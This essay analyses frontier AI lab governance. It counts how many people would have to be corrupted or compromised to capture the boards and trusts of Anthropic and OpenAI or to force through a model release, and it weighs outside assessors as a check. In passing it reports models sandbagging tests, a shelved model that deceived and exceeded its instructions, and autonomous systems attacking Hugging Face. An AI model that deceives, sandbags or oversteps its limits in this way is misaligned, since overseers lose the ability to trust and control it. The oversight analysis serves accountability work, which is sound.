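Requiring more votes would not have helped the board's decision hold. Since October 2025, OpenAI has required a two-thirds vote of its non-employee directors to dismiss its chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). That rule makes a dismissal harder to pass but does not make it easier to enforce.

Better preparation might have helped, but it would have made the plan harder to keep secret. If each person the directors consulted had a 10% chance of warning Altman, consulting ten people would have created a 65% chance that at least one would warn him, and he needed to change only one director's mind.

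The directors could have prepared their evidence without consulting many people. An outside lawyer could have reduced the 52 pages to a few incidents, checked them against original documents and had a public summary ready for the announcement. The board could then have placed Altman on paid leave for 30 days while an investigator interviewed witnesses who would have been too risky to approach beforehand. Altman could still have called the staff while on leave, but an interim replacement could have defended waiting for the findings more easily than an unexplained dismissal.

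The board also needed Murati's agreement in advance. By Toner's account, Murati wanted the directors to legitimise the decision, while they were relying on her to legitimise it. They could have asked her to sign the announcement and explain her part in the decision to the staff. Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her for a long time, so asking would have told her little that was new. If she had refused, the directors would have known before the vote that they had no successor.

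Microsoft would have been harder to deal with. OpenAI could have sought a contract that barred Microsoft from recruiting its staff en masse for, say, six months after a change of chief executive. Competition law might limit such a clause, and Microsoft would have wanted something in return. The share sale would have been simpler to handle. OpenAI could have sought terms that let the sale go ahead whoever was in charge, or the board could have waited until it closed. A second cloud supplier would have reduced Microsoft's leverage only if that supplier could run OpenAI's largest models on its own, and few companies had enough chips for that in 2023.

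## How many people would have to be captured to control a leading lab's board today?

Anthropic's board has seven seats, so four corrupt directors can win any ordinary vote of the full board. They may not keep control for long, because whoever elected them can replace them. Lasting control requires capturing the electors, which at Anthropic also takes at least four people (three trustees and one director). At OpenAI it takes about five people, and at Meta it takes one. These figures are calculated from the companies' rules, and no company has published them.

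### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its share offering. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the final prospectus's rules for electing directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of that vote, so in practice the founders choose them. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no say in these elections, because their shares carry no general vote.

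The trust has five posts, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The serving trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. Each trustee serves a one-year term and can be reappointed without limit.

| Body | Members | Capture number | Blocking number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust, all posts filled | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Trust, one post vacant | 4 | 3 | 2 |
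| Founders' company | 7 | 4 | 4 |

(The table assumes that the trust elects directors by a majority of its serving trustees, as it does new trustees.)

The vacancy makes the trust easier to block but no easier to capture. Two of the four trustees can stop it from electing a director or filling its own empty post. They could also hold out for a fifth trustee they liked, and if the other two gave in to end the stalemate, the pair and the new trustee would form a majority of three.

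Neither set of electors runs the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Someone who captured the trust could not order a model's release without first replacing some directors, which other people would notice.

### The contested seat

Three captured trustees cannot freely replace all four of the trust's directors. One is a "designated" director, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains, relaying a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to Anthropic's employees.

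The captured trustees can install three directors, but the designated director stays unless the committee or the employees agree to a change. The founders' company elects the three other directors. At a full meeting, the trust's new directors have three of the seven votes and need one more director to form a majority. The shortest route to lasting control therefore requires capturing three trustees and one director.

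Four captured founders would be in a similar position. They could elect three directors and would also need a fourth vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. They could do this through the designated seat. If its holder agreed with the founders and the trust then tried to remove that director, the committee and the employees could refuse, and the founders' side would keep four votes.

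In effect, each side has three safe seats, and the employees settle disputes over the seventh. The trust still has an advantage, because it nominates the director and the employees can only reject its choice. The trust could also avoid the employee vote by alleging misconduct, though a director who thought the charge false could challenge it in court.

The committee that decides whether to involve the employees can obstruct the trust, and it is not neutral. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on it, as KSL reported. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for that exemption because of the trust's power over the board, which allowed Amodei to join.

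Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' special shares in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In the October filing, Anthropic limited those shares to a few matters and excluded the co-founders from holding them. An employee vote protects well against secret bribes, because bribing a majority of several thousand employees one at a time would be hopeless. It would do little to stop a popular chief executive, who could more easily influence employees together because many own shares and hear the same news, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

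### When founders leave or disagree

The founders' company acts by a majority of its remaining founders. If there is no majority, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Its special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days (both rules are from Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Until then, the share keeps its 50.1%, however few founders are left.

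| Founders remaining | Needed to control the 50.1% | Enough to prevent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Four people control three board seats today, and two could do so later under the same rules. If those two were Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, counting them as separate overseers would probably overstate their independence. The founders may choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网.

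With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote always produces a majority if everyone votes. A deadlock is possible if some abstain, if there are three or more candidates, or if a departure leaves an even number. With six founders, three could refuse to support the others' candidate, and the choice would then pass to ordinary shareholders. An investor who already had the support of most of those shareholders would only need to divide the founders.

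For now, the founders would have considerable influence in that situation. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or about 1.7 billion in total, roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the recipients vote those shares themselves, a quarrel among the founders will give outsiders more power in ten years than it would today.

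### Empty chairs

Before the listing, Anthropic's board had six sitting directors, three elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break ties. According to loops, the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The seventh seat also belonged to the trust, but Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May, and it was still empty in late October.

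If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been three to three, and Dario Amodei would have decided it. So for at least five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not have one. The groups may never have split this way. Still, an unfilled seat weakened the trust without anyone having to corrupt a trustee.

It is unclear whether the tie-break still exists. loops expected Anthropic to rewrite its charter again at the listing, which may have removed the rule. The tie-break makes a large difference when directors are absent. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and unless a company's own rules require more, Delaware law lets a board act by a majority vote of the directors present, as long as they fill a majority of its seats. Vacant seats count towards the total, so at least four of Anthropic's directors must attend even when only six are in office.

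| Directors attending | Votes needed | Votes needed if the chief executive breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3, including the chief executive |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2, including the chief executive |

If four directors attend a meeting, three votes decide under the ordinary rule. If the chief executive has a tie-breaking vote, the chief executive and one other director could win a vote. Delaware also lets a company lower its quorum to a third of its board seats. On a board of seven, that means three directors, two of whom could then decide.

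This changes the count for the captured trust as well. Its three new directors lose at a full meeting if the other four vote together, but they win if any two of those four are missing. They might have to wait a while for such a meeting, since directors can usually join by telephone and are entitled to notice of special meetings. Their chances are better in an emergency, when some directors may be asleep or on a plane.

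Directors can also cause deadlock by staying away. Four absences prevent a meeting when all seven seats are filled, and three are enough when one seat is vacant. Delaware law generally requires every director's written consent for the board to act without a meeting, so a single director can prevent this by refusing.

A lab could remove the attendance problem by requiring four votes for its most serious decisions, however many directors attend. But if only four attended, any one of them could block the decision. That seems reasonable for weakening a safety rule, which can wait a week, but it would be a mistake for an urgent halt.

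The simplest protection is to fill vacancies quickly. A charter could let a named outside body choose a temporary director if the trust leaves a seat open for more than, say, 60 days. That would also stop two trustees from deciding the balance of the board by refusing to vote.

### The easiest way to change the rules

A strict voting rule is only as strong as the rule for repealing it. If a board needs six votes out of seven to weaken its safety policy but only four to change that requirement, four directors can repeal the requirement and weaken the policy on the same day. An attacker will look for the easiest route, so a structure's capture number is the smallest number of people that any route requires.

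Critics of Anthropic's trust made this argument well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that majority was easy to assemble, the trust could exercise power only as long as investors tolerated it. Outsiders could not tell how easy that would be, because the trust agreement was secret.

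In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers defended the stockholders' power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. They argued that the arrangement was new and might go wrong in unforeseen ways. They had reason to worry about overseers whom nobody can dismiss. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, for example, "couldn’t easily be removed", a critic told Fortune.

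Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the voting thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives some thresholds from an earlier charter. A change to the trust's rights could be approved either by holders of 85% of the general voting power or by a combination of shareholder groups, including holders of 75% of most voting preferred stock. Changing the charter also required the votes of 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so two directors could have blocked a change.

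According to 凤凰网's account of the October filing, ending the trust without its consent takes a vote of 85% of ordinary shareholders. That threshold is very high for a listed company. If the rule counts all ordinary shares in existence, small investors who never vote count as opponents. The founders' 1.7 billion ordinary shares could be nearly enough to block the change alone. By a rough estimate, they make up 15% of the shares left after excluding the non-voting stakes of Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund.

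If the founders' special share counts too, nobody can reach 85% without it, and even a group that included it would need about 70% of the ordinary vote. So the trust looks less exposed to investors than its critics feared, partly because the two largest outside investors have no general vote. If those investors sold their shares to unrelated buyers, the shares would normally carry votes, but the votes would probably be spread among many owners.

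But according to 凤凰网, the trust itself can also decide to withdraw if the board approves, which is easier than meeting the 85% rule. If ordinary majorities are enough for both steps, this takes three trustees and four directors. Three captured trustees can install three directors, so they again need only one more director. Requiring the board's approval protects the trust against a rash decision by honest trustees, but it adds little protection once somebody has captured most of them.

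Captured trustees would usually keep their power, because they could use it. The withdrawal route suits an attacker who cannot corrupt the trustees but can wear them down, perhaps with lawsuits or a government's displeasure. Trustees who would never elect a bad director might still give up their power if they decided the trust was no longer worth the trouble.

Secrecy made this hard to judge. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops describes one such power more narrowly, saying that Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and that the trust could then try to stop them through its directors. Because this power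 depends on those directors, it is weaker than a veto if one of them is missing.

### Are these the right people to capture?

Mowshowitz has a different objection, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promises expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

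The four trustees have reputations to lose and other things to do, which probably makes them hard to bribe. They seem easier to deceive, because one false summary could mislead all of them if none can judge a dangerous-capability test without help. Adding one trustee who could read the raw results would help more than adding two eminent generalists.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Kevin Frazier (2026) discussed the filing with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. Frazier's point to Stokel-Walker was that the board has no explicit final say over a dangerous release. If he is right, capturing the board is a slow way to get a dangerous model released, and an honest majority offers only weak protection against such a release. The board could still dismiss the executives who made the decision, but perhaps only after the release.

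### Capturing a trust one member at a time

Bribing three trustees in the same week would be difficult and conspicuous, but a patient attacker could take several years, for instance by befriending one trustee, recommending a second and waiting for a third to retire. The trust chooses its own members, so three captured trustees would keep their majority by renewing each other's terms, and could replace the other two within a year.

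Cryptographers call this kind of attacker a "mobile adversary", a concept Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung introduced in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991). It resembles a virus spreading through a network, taking over some machines while the operators clean others. Over ten years it might infect every machine, so a limit on the total number of infections would be useless. Ostrovsky and Yung instead limit the number infected in any one period, and show that the network can keep working if machines recover as fast as the virus spreads.

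To recover a computer, you erase it and start again from a clean copy. The machines also replace their shares of any secret, so whatever the virus stole last month is useless this month. A trustee can't be erased, so the nearest equivalent is for colleagues who are still honest to decide whether to renew the trustee, after looking hard enough to find out whether he or she is compromised.

A simple model shows how much the quality of that decision matters. An attacker corrupts one more of five trustees every year. At the end of the year, each corrupt trustee has some chance of being caught, and the honest majority replaces those it catches with honest people. If the attacker ever has three at once, the trust is lost for good. (The model is original to this calculation, and its figures are invented.)

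| Chance that the annual review catches a corrupt trustee | Average years until capture |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 111 |

One-year terms therefore give almost no protection if renewal is a formality. A review that catches one in five corrupt trustees delays capture by less than a year. A review that catches four in five delays it by about a century, because the attacker keeps losing trustees before having three at once. Real attackers would often fail to corrupt anyone in a given year, so the table understates how long the trust would last, but the steep rise it shows is still useful.

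Small boards often renew their members out of politeness, and Anthropic's rules let trustees be renewed indefinitely. A serious review before renewal might check each trustee's finances, contacts and voting record. An outside firm should probably do this, because people are poor at investigating colleagues they like. But the firm would then be an overseer too, and if it were captured, it could clear corrupt trustees and denounce honest ones.

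Outside appointment deals with the other half of the problem, which is that capture is permanent. If a separate honest body decided on renewals in the same model, three corrupt trustees could not protect each other, and the trust could recover. The attacker would have a majority in about a quarter of all years if the chance of detection were 50%, and in about one year in a hundred if it were 80%. Both figures are better than permanent loss, but still worrying, because the trust might need only one bad year to do serious damage.

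Someone can capture the outside body too, so it helps most when its members have little in common with the trustees and the two bodies cannot easily fail together. For example, a court or a university could appoint two of the five trustees, and the trust could appoint the rest. A captured majority of three could still outvote the other two, but it could never remove them as witnesses.

No outsider appoints the trustees of Anthropic's trust. Its designers said that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. That might stop trustees who break the agreement, but it would be much harder to challenge trustees who follow it and still elect bad directors.

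After the founders' special share disappears, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reported. This would slow a captured trust, which might need three years to replace all four of the directors it appoints if it had to wait for their terms to end.

But the trust can also remove its directors, and a captured trust would use that power. The employees might protect the designated director, but the trust could remove the other three at once. Staggered terms therefore do little to slow a takeover unless removal requires a reason. They would also slow honest electors trying to replace directors whom somebody else had captured.

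### OpenAI's single line of control

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so a captured Foundation could stay captured, as Anthropic's trust could. OpenAI has no founders' company or employee vote to oppose the Foundation.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman. When all eight attend, five votes are needed to pass a decision, and four directors can block it. If only five attend and a majority of those present decides, three votes are enough. Adding or losing one director would change these figures only slightly.

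Seven of the parent's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the safety committee and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Any five of the eight would therefore have included at least four of the company's seven directors, so an attacker who captured a majority of the parent's board would also have had a majority of the company's, without replacing anyone.

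Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. One condition was that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. Two such directors can ask difficult questions and warn the authorities, but they cannot win a vote by themselves. On a board of eight, the six who served on both boards would still have one more than the five votes needed for a majority. The separate directors could block a decision by themselves only if there were four of them, enough to force a tie.

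The overlap matters most when the Foundation has to judge the company. If the company's directors approved a reckless plan, most of the Foundation's directors would be reviewing their own decision. They would have heard the same briefings and might find it embarrassing to change their minds.

Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive takes a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors, so any three of them can block it, whether there are six, seven or eight. In 2023, Altman's and Greg Brockman's votes counted, so Altman needed only one more director to keep his job. Although dismissal now requires a larger share of the vote, he would need three outsiders, because insiders' votes no longer count.

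If the two-thirds rule binds only the company's board, the Foundation may have an easier route. In principle, an ordinary majority of its directors, five of eight, could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But this would be very public, and staff and investors would have plenty of time to object.

The outside check on OpenAI's board comes from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and can go to court if directors betray the charity's purpose. This makes permanent capture less likely than it would be for a purely private body. But the process is slow, and an attorney general is an elected politician who may have other priorities or face pressure from whoever captured the board.

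### Labs with one controlling owner

At some of the other leading labs, the capture number is one because a single shareholder can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace its directors whenever he likes. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. At both companies, the blocking number is also one for anything that needs shareholders' consent.

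Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes, though neither has a majority alone. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's management can overrule the lab on a release without any trustee's agreement.

An owner like Zuckerberg is immune to some of the attacks in this section. Nobody can outvote him by filling board seats or exploiting a vacancy, and he is too rich for an ordinary bribe. But he can still be deceived, threatened or wrong, and the other shareholders don't have enough votes to stop him. They also won't choose who gets his shares when he no longer holds them.

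## Who must approve a model's release, and can one person override them?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a model's release depends on a short chain of staff and executives and doesn't require a board vote. Directors matter mostly because they can intervene, or dismiss an executive afterwards. One person can push a release through at OpenAI if nobody intervenes, while at Anthropic it probably takes two.

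### Steps in series and in parallel

We can find these numbers by drawing each approval as a door between the finished model and the public. Approvals in series are doors along one corridor, and a release must pass through all of them, whereas approvals in parallel are doors side by side, and a release needs to pass through only one.

For steps in series, the minimum number of people needed to push a release through is the sum of the capture numbers, and the minimum needed to stop it is the smallest blocking number. For steps in parallel, the minimum needed to push it through is the smallest capture number, and the minimum needed to stop it is the sum of the blocking numbers. Anyone who sits at two steps counts once.

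Suppose two test engineers must both sign off on a model, and then two members of a committee of three must approve it. Pushing a release through takes four people, while a single engineer can stop it. If the lab adds an emergency route that needs only the chief executive's approval, a corrupt chief executive can push a release through alone. Stopping a release then takes two people, because an engineer must block the ordinary route and the chief executive must decline to use the emergency one.

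The drawing also has to show whether each step is a binding vote, a right to halt, or advice. A binding vote blocks the release until enough people approve it, so an approver who is ill or uninformed holds it up. With a right to halt, the release goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so the same person lets it through. Advice may change an honest decision-maker's mind, but it adds nothing to either number.

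### One decision-maker at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which can ask for more tests or recommend either release or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model.

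Under the framework, the chief executive can decide without the group's participation. The group cannot delay the decision either, because it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or his delegate also appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A compromised chair alone could therefore change the group's advice, which a compromised chief executive could ignore anyway.

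Two bodies at OpenAI can intervene: the board, which can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports. Stokel-Walker explains that since October 2025, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

In late 2025 the committee had four members. If it decides by majority, three must vote to halt a release, so two can block a halt. Any four of the Foundation's eight directors could prevent the board from reversing a decision. Altman and three other directors, two of them from the committee, could therefore have released a model over the opposition of everyone else at OpenAI.

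But Altman needs none of those three if the committee doesn't act in time. Its members have other jobs, and OpenAI releases models quickly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. So the capture number is four when every honest director is alert and well informed, but it falls to one when they are too busy to act in time.

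OpenAI could remove this dependence on alertness by replacing the right to halt a release with a binding vote for its most dangerous models. Releasing one would then require approval from the chief executive and three committee members, even if the other members were busy. Two committee members could hold up a good model by staying away, but that seems acceptable if the rule covers only a few models a year.

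The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework. Proposed changes go to the advisory group for a recommendation and then through the same decision process as a release. The only decision the advisory group can make itself is whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, so its chair could exempt such a model from the whole review.

The person who decides whether an OpenAI model meets the safety standard can also decide what the standard is, unless the board objects. Both powers mattered in 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model was close to that level.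 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach it and set out stronger safeguards, which may well have been good ones. OpenAI launched the model later that month.

### Two signatures at Anthropic, three councils at Google

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the release decision to two people, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" who administers the policy. Together they judged whether the tests and safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the underlying report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body had a vote, but each could object before the release.

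Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The figures below assume that the policy still requires the two signatures and that boards and committees decide by majority.

| Fewest people who can | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Push a release through if no director steps in | 1 | 2 |
| Push it through against all the other directors | 4 | 5 |
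| Refuse a release that everyone else wants | 1 | 1 |
| Stop a release that the executives want | 3 | 4 |

Anthropic's five are the two signers and three more directors. With Dario Amodei, those three make four of the seven directors, enough to keep the board from intervening. The four in the last row are a majority of the board. At OpenAI, three committee members are enough, because the committee can halt a release without the rest of the board.

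Requiring two signatures to release a model is safer than requiring one, but perhaps not by much at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, who became the responsible scaling officer in 2024, founded the company with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and owns about as many shares, so a delay would cost them similar sums. And if Amodei can replace an officer who refuses to sign, compromising him alone is enough, so the capture number is one. A rule that only the board may dismiss the officer would prevent this with almost no downside.

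Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter than OpenAI's about changing the rules. The two signers could propose a change, but the board had to approve it after consulting the trust. Board approval took four directors' votes at a full meeting, whereas OpenAI's framework requires only the chief executive's approval.

At Google DeepMind, groups decide whether to release a model. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability needs a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find that case adequate before general release. The framework lists three councils as examples of bodies that would approve the lab's response when a model nears such a level: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" a Google compliance council.

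The number of people needed to push a model through or stop it depends on how that "and/or" is read. Suppose each of the three councils has five members (a number invented for this example) and decides by majority. If all three must approve, it takes nine people to push a model through and three to stop it. If approval from any one council is enough, those numbers are reversed. Whoever chooses the council may then matter more than its members, because that person can send a doubtful model to the most lenient council. Google could prevent this by specifying in advance which council reviews each kind of risk.

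### A test in India

These numbers mean little if a release can bypass the approval chain. Before GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some results had come from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

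OpenAI's directors heard about it by chance. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an employee stopped one of them in the corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

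Releases formally needed the safety board's approval, but Microsoft had a working copy of the model and its own users, so it could bypass the board. The capture number was therefore the number of people at Microsoft needed to start a test. They needn't have been corrupt, and may have thought that a small trial didn't count as a release.

OpenAI's current framework closes part of this gap because it covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally and any significant change in how it deploys an existing one. But a written rule already existed at the time of the Indian test and did not stop it. A software permission check, like the one in OpenAI's Control Room, could do more by refusing to serve any outside user until it finds a signed approval for that model. A partner that runs the model on its own machines would have to install the same check.

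### The report that everyone reads

At OpenAI, the advisory group and the chief executive both work from the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. The committee can demand more information, but it has to know what to ask for. Whoever writes the reports can therefore determine what all of them decide. The writer doesn't need to invent a result, since leaving out one test or describing a failure as a fault in the test equipment could be enough.

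A false test result can come from the model itself. OpenAI's framework covers "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. In such cases, it calls for either a better way of drawing out the model's abilities or a cautious upper bound on them. Both remedies depend on somebody suspecting that the result is false.

The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. They would help against a careless reading of the evidence, but if the report they are given is false, they can be as wrong as the group. An outsider who runs separate tests is a much better protection. OpenAI promises such testing only for models it thinks warrant it, and only "when available and feasible".

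A less conspicuous rule may help more than either. Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. An engineer who ran a test can compare the summary with her own results. Dozens of people can therefore check the summary, if they think to ask for it and have a safe way to report a discrepancy.

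### Outside assessors

Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the lab first. Its main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo Research wants outsiders to work inside the lab with the same access as employees.

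Anthropic promised to admit such assessors, and on 12 September Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

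None of the four gets a vote or a right to halt, so every number in the table stays the same, but they can change what the decision-makers know. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take complaints about its access directly to the committee. The committee will then have at least one account of OpenAI's testing that OpenAI's staff did not write. This matters because the committee's right to halt is of little use if it has no independent reason to use it.

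Critics say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

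A rough calculation suggests that the critics are right to care about access more than anything else. Suppose a lab's own tests miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. An outside team can examine 40% of the places where the flaw might be, and finds 80% of the flaws in what it examines. If the two sets of tests fail independently, both miss the flaw 6.8% of the time. Making the outsiders perfect at their job would reduce this only to 6%, while giving the original team full access would reduce it to 2%. (All these figures are invented.)

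Of these restrictions, the approved list of employees seems the most harmful. OpenAI controls the list, and an employee who knew that a manager had altered a test report would be among the most useful people to interview. Transluce also may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but these limits withhold information only from the public, not from the committee. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

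Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls well short of Altman's promise.

The assessors have interests too. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but it hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI would have to grant deeper access. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that could sell itself to the company it assesses has a large conflict of interest, even if it turns down the sale. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and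 cooling-off periods, which are the right kind of remedy.

These assessments also take weeks or months, and the lab can release a model before they are finished. The committee could change that by announcing that it will halt any model rated Critical until it has read an outside report on it. The assessors would still only advise the committee, but one of them could block a release by deliberately delaying the report, so the committee would need to set a deadline for it.

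Internal use needs the same attention as release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed a dedicated board to supervise decisions about internal use and a dedicated team to enforce them through monitoring. If the board's approval were binding, it would add an approval step for internal use, which some labs may not have.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without asking for further directions.

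Jain explained the decision, but she did not necessarily make it. The framework gave it to Altman or someone he had designated. The advisory group may have persuaded him not to release the model, or he may already have opposed releasing it. The committee may also have let him know that it would step in. Outsiders could not have told these possibilities apart.

The episode does show that OpenAI's tests can find a serious fault in a model close to its launch, and that the bad news can reach someone with the power to act on it. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone in the approval chain can stop a release that the chief executive wants. To learn that, we would need a case in which someone stopped a release he wanted.

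OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by stopping this model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a strong product on sale, and another incident after the Hugging Face attack would have been very embarrassing. Suppose a lab with an effective independent check would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and a lab whose chief executive could do as he liked would shelve it 60% of the time. An observer who thought it 50% likely that OpenAI had an effective check should then raise that only to 60%. Shelving the model would be stronger evidence if it had been OpenAI's only new one in a year.

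OpenAI could make the next case more informative by publishing the advisory group's recommendation, the name of the person who decided, and whether the committee reviewed the decision. This would not reveal how the model works, and over time it would let outsiders count how often the chief executive overrules his advisers, which is probably the most useful figure they lack.

### What the law adds

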